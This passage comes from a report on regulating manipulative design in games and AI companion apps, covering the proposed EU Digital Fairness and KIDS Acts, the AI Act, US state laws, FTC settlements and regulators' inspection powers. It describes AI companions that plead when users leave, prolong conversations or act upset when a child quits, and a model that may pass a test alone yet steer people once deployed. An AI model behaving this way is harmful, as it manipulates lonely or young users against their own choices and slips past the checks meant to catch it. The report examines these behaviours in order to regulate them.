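| One-year holdout | 20,000 users without streaks or notifications and everyone else | Share of people over their own time limit | Those features could plausibly add 3 points or more, overall or among the loneliest tenth |

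The auditor writes 120 scenarios for the simulated conversations and runs each one ten times per group. Two people check every reply that the AI grader flags. A limit of 2% is strict, but Flourish met it in the farewell study. Sales offers need a different rule because the app is allowed to make them. The concern is that it might make more to lonely people.

The test includes a waiting list because the plainer version of the app might also draw people away from their friends. Comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal an effect they share, so the test also compares people using the full app with people on the waiting list, who have no app.

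In the table, "could plausibly" refers to the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data. The auditor calculates this interval, and the app fails if it reaches 3 points. With 4,350 people per group and about half of them over their limit, the interval extends roughly 2.1 points either side of the measured effect. An app with a measured increase of 0.5 points would pass because its interval ends at 2.6, while one with a measured increase of 1.5 points would fail because its interval extends to 3.6.

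Under the more common rule, an app fails only if the trial finds a statistically significant effect, which rewards companies for running small trials. Under the auditor's stricter rule, even a completely harmless app would almost always fail a trial with 385 people per group, because the confidence interval would extend about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. The drawback of the stricter rule is that a harmless app would still fail the full-sized trial about one time in five, though the company could then pay for a larger trial.

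The 3-point limit is a judgement about how much harm to accept. For this app, it means up to 60,000 people spending more time than they wanted to. The auditor should publish the limit before the tests begin, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. The simulated conversations take little time to run, and the company should repeat them whenever it updates the model. An update can immediately change how a companion says goodbye, long before a three-month trial could detect the effect.

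## What the law bans and what it lets regulators inspect

The auditor of that companion app could withhold streaks from 20,000 people for a year because the company agreed. Few laws would have required the company to agree. Most rules on steering, whether in force or proposed, ban particular practices or require notices, and regulators then have to find out whether companies comply.

### Time as well as money

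The broadest of these rules, the Digital Fairness Act, is still a proposal. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, presented it on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it. The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, and companies would have 12 months to comply once it entered into force.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would cover every business with an online interface, including a studio that sells extra levels inside a single-player game, while a similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, such as social networks.

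The proposal also lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. They include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). *Blockcraft 3D*'s message that people were protesting the player's absence might be a good test case. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law, which would help if chatbots learn new tactics.

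The definition of a "transactional decision" may matter more than the list. Under the 2005 directive, regulators generally ask whether a practice is likely to make consumers take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. If only purchases counted, regulators could do little about a chatbot that keeps people talking without selling them anything, as Jessie did with its "one more thing" reply. The Digital Fairness Act would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A regulator could then act even if the reply only prolonged the conversation, though it would still have to show that the reply was unfair.

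*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification, because lawyers had already begun to interpret the old rules this way. Even so, a written definition would save regulators from arguing the point in every case. It could also bring hidden difficulty adjustment under consumer law. When the studio secretly made puzzle boards easier, more players came back the next day, and its own A/B test would be the best evidence that the extra players would otherwise have stayed away. It is much less certain that a court would call the boards manipulative, since they put no pressure on anyone.

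The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. Besides age and disability, a regulator could consider a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Sibony and colleagues see this as progress, because vulnerability would no longer depend on belonging to a category. But Domínguez de Olazábal points out that loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to commercial pressure. If a company's app sent pleading messages only to lonely users, the company's lawyers would probably argue that ordinary loneliness isn't grave enough to count.

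### An off switch for streaks

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including streaks, autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. Its main requirement is that companies let users turn these features off. The Commission considered having companies turn them off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt businesses and spoil the experience for consumers.

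Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies have tested and profit from. She expects a repeat of cookie banners and fears that companies could use the switch to defend themselves against a charge of manipulation. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't represent consumers in general.

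Many people like their streaks, and some would never discover a feature that was off when they installed the app, which supports the Commission's position. But the default matters most for people who never open the settings. A regulator could settle part of the argument by having a few companies randomly assign new users to have the feature on or off by default, and measure how many exceed their own time limits.

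An off switch also suits a game's streak better than an AI companion's simulated affection, because removing the affection would make the companion a different product. A more useful switch for companions would turn off only the pleading when a user says goodbye and the messages about missing the user.

### Loot boxes and sales to children

According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), the Digital Fairness Act would also ban games from selling loot boxes and pay-to-win items, which give paying players an advantage, to anyone under 18 in the EU. Games would have to show the real-money price of items sold for virtual currency. If a product is directed at minors, or its maker knows minors use it, paid virtual currency would stay disabled for them until a parent approved it.

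Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the restrictions "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's article of that name (2026). They warned that the act would be "game over" for the European industry. Their concern is easiest to understand for free-to-play studios, which have little other income. Petrov thinks it is unclear how many games would count as aimed at minors. If nearly every popular game does, studios would have to check players' ages or change what they sell to everyone.

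The Commission's proposal is milder than consumer groups wanted. In March, BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called for a complete ban on paid loot boxes and premium currencies. The proposal would still let studios sell loot boxes to adults, including problem gamblers.

Some pressure on children is already illegal. The 2005 directive bans advertising that directly urges children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, and the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps this ban. In 2024, the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million for practices that included such appeals in *Fortnite*'s shop. Epic disputed the fine. *Kick the Buddy*, in which a character tells players to buy something, may therefore break existing law in Europe, but the law is enforced only if someone plays the game, notices the line and brings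 a case.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similarly used general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC alleged that confusing buttons in *Fortnite* led players to buy things by accident. It also agreed to a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. In January 2025, the company behind *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million over allegations that it had misled players about the odds and cost of its prizes and had broken children's privacy rules. The company may not sell loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent, and it must disclose its odds and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money.

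These settlements bind only the companies that signed them, though other studios can learn from them what the FTC objects to. They also concern money and personal data, so neither settlement would stop a game from using a crying pet to keep a child playing.

### Chatbots that act as friends

The EU has no law in force that deals specifically with AI companions, but on 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed one, the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"). Like the Digital Fairness Act, it still needs approval. As Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, the act would apply both to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

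By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Inside a game or social network, a chatbot could not start automatically or appear prominently, and the service could not encourage minors to use the chatbot. These rules could be awkward for a studio whose story depends on an LLM-driven ally, if that character counts as an AI companion. Roeingh finds it hard to predict where the boundaries of the act's definitions lie.

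The main criticism is that nobody knows when attachment becomes dependence. A lonely teenager who finds a chatbot comforting may talk to it every day without being harmed, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. A company could reasonably complain that it can't follow a rule without knowing where the limit is.

Some cases are clear enough to enforce, though. Roeingh's examples include a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Regulators could publish tests for these behaviours and set a limit in advance. A detailed list would be easier to follow than the general duty but easier to evade. A chatbot that stops using one tactic may learn another, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The general duty would cover the new tactic too, so there is a good case for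 having both.

The limit on memory would make a companion seem less like someone who knows the child, but a chatbot with no record of last night's conversation about suicide may miss a warning the next day. The safety exception should help, but the company would have to decide which memories qualify.

Parents can't be the only safeguard either. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of French families. In it, 40% of children aged 11 and 12 reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

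New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours in a long conversation that they are not talking to a human. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It has similar rules on self-harm and requires companies to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue.

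These reminders address only part of the problem, because people who know that a companion is virtual can still become attached to it. An early version of the California bill would also have required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

SB 243 exempts a video-game character that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual matters. A studio that wants the exemption has to stop players from talking the character into other subjects. That may be difficult, as Epic found with Darth Vader.

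Australia has focused on age checks and content. Under industry codes in force since March 2026, providers of AI companions must keep minors away from sexual material and material that encourages self-harm. The codes do not prohibit a companion from begging a child not to leave.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, unlike the two proposals, is already law, and its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if these techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million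 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A technique can be banned for its effect, even if the company never aimed to distort people's decisions. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission gives the example of a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and hands out unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. This is close to a pet game whose algorithm learns that children come back when the pet cries.

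A minute and a half of extra conversation wouldn't count as significant harm, however, and neither would a few dollars spent at a gate. Harm that builds up over months might, but a regulator would need long-term evidence that the AI had caused it. The Digital Fairness Act would cover many of these smaller cases, because its ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't require significant harm.

### Free expression

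Rules about what a character may say also raise free speech questions, especially in the United States. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors and held that games have the same constitutional protection as books and films. A law that banned a companion from saying "I'll miss you" would face a similar challenge.

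Courts haven't resolved whether a chatbot's replies have this protection too. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and the parties later settled. Rules about odds, prices and accidental purchases are less likely to be struck down, because American courts don't protect misleading commercial claims.

Legislators can reduce the conflict by regulating how a product responds to a user's decision instead of the emotion in a story. The law could still allow a scene in which a dying companion begs the hero to stay, which may be the best scene in a game. It could restrict a companion who begs when the player presses "quit", because that interferes with a decision outside the story.

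### Who may look inside

A ban has little effect on hidden steering if nobody can find it. The rules differ widely in what they would give someone who wanted to check:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an investigator could use |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Investigations by national authorities and, in large cross-border cases, the Commission |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | The company's risk assessment from before release, and its later monitoring |
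| AI Act's ban on manipulation | In force | Investigations by national authorities |
| New York's companion law | In force | Investigations by the state's attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | In force | A published protocol on self-harm and, from July 2027, yearly counts of crisis referrals |
| FTC settlements | In force for the companies that signed | Compliance reports and records that the FTC can demand |

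Only the KIDS Act would require the maker of an ordinary AI companion to check for emotional dependence before release, and the smallest companies would not have to monitor for it after release. Roeingh notes that the relevant article doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. A regulator might therefore receive a careful assessment of a companion's personality without learning whether the model was rewarded for long conversations during training. California's yearly counts won't show this either, and legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 243 before passing it.

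The AI Act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate serious risks. Developers that sign a voluntary code, including OpenAI and Google, agree to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models, demand documents and test a model itself. But a model that passes a test on its own could still steer people once it is inside a companion app.

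The Digital Services Act gives independent researchers their strongest rights. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Most single-player games and companion apps aren't covered by these rules because they are too small or don't count as platforms.

Regulators can also demand information before they accuse anyone. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai's maker, to explain how they make money from engagement with AI companions and how they test for harm. A month later, Australia's online safety regulator sent legal notices to four AI companion companies, including the makers of Chai and Nomi, about how they protect children.

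How much a regulator learns from a demand for information depends on what it asks for. If it asks whether an AI companion is safe, the company can send the tests that went well. The regulator should also demand the records that an auditor inside the company would start with, on the model's training and on rejected versions of the product. South Korea's regulator needed Nexon's internal messages to learn how staff had discussed the odds the company kept secret, and a companion's maker may have similar messages about how it chose what the companion says when users say goodbye.
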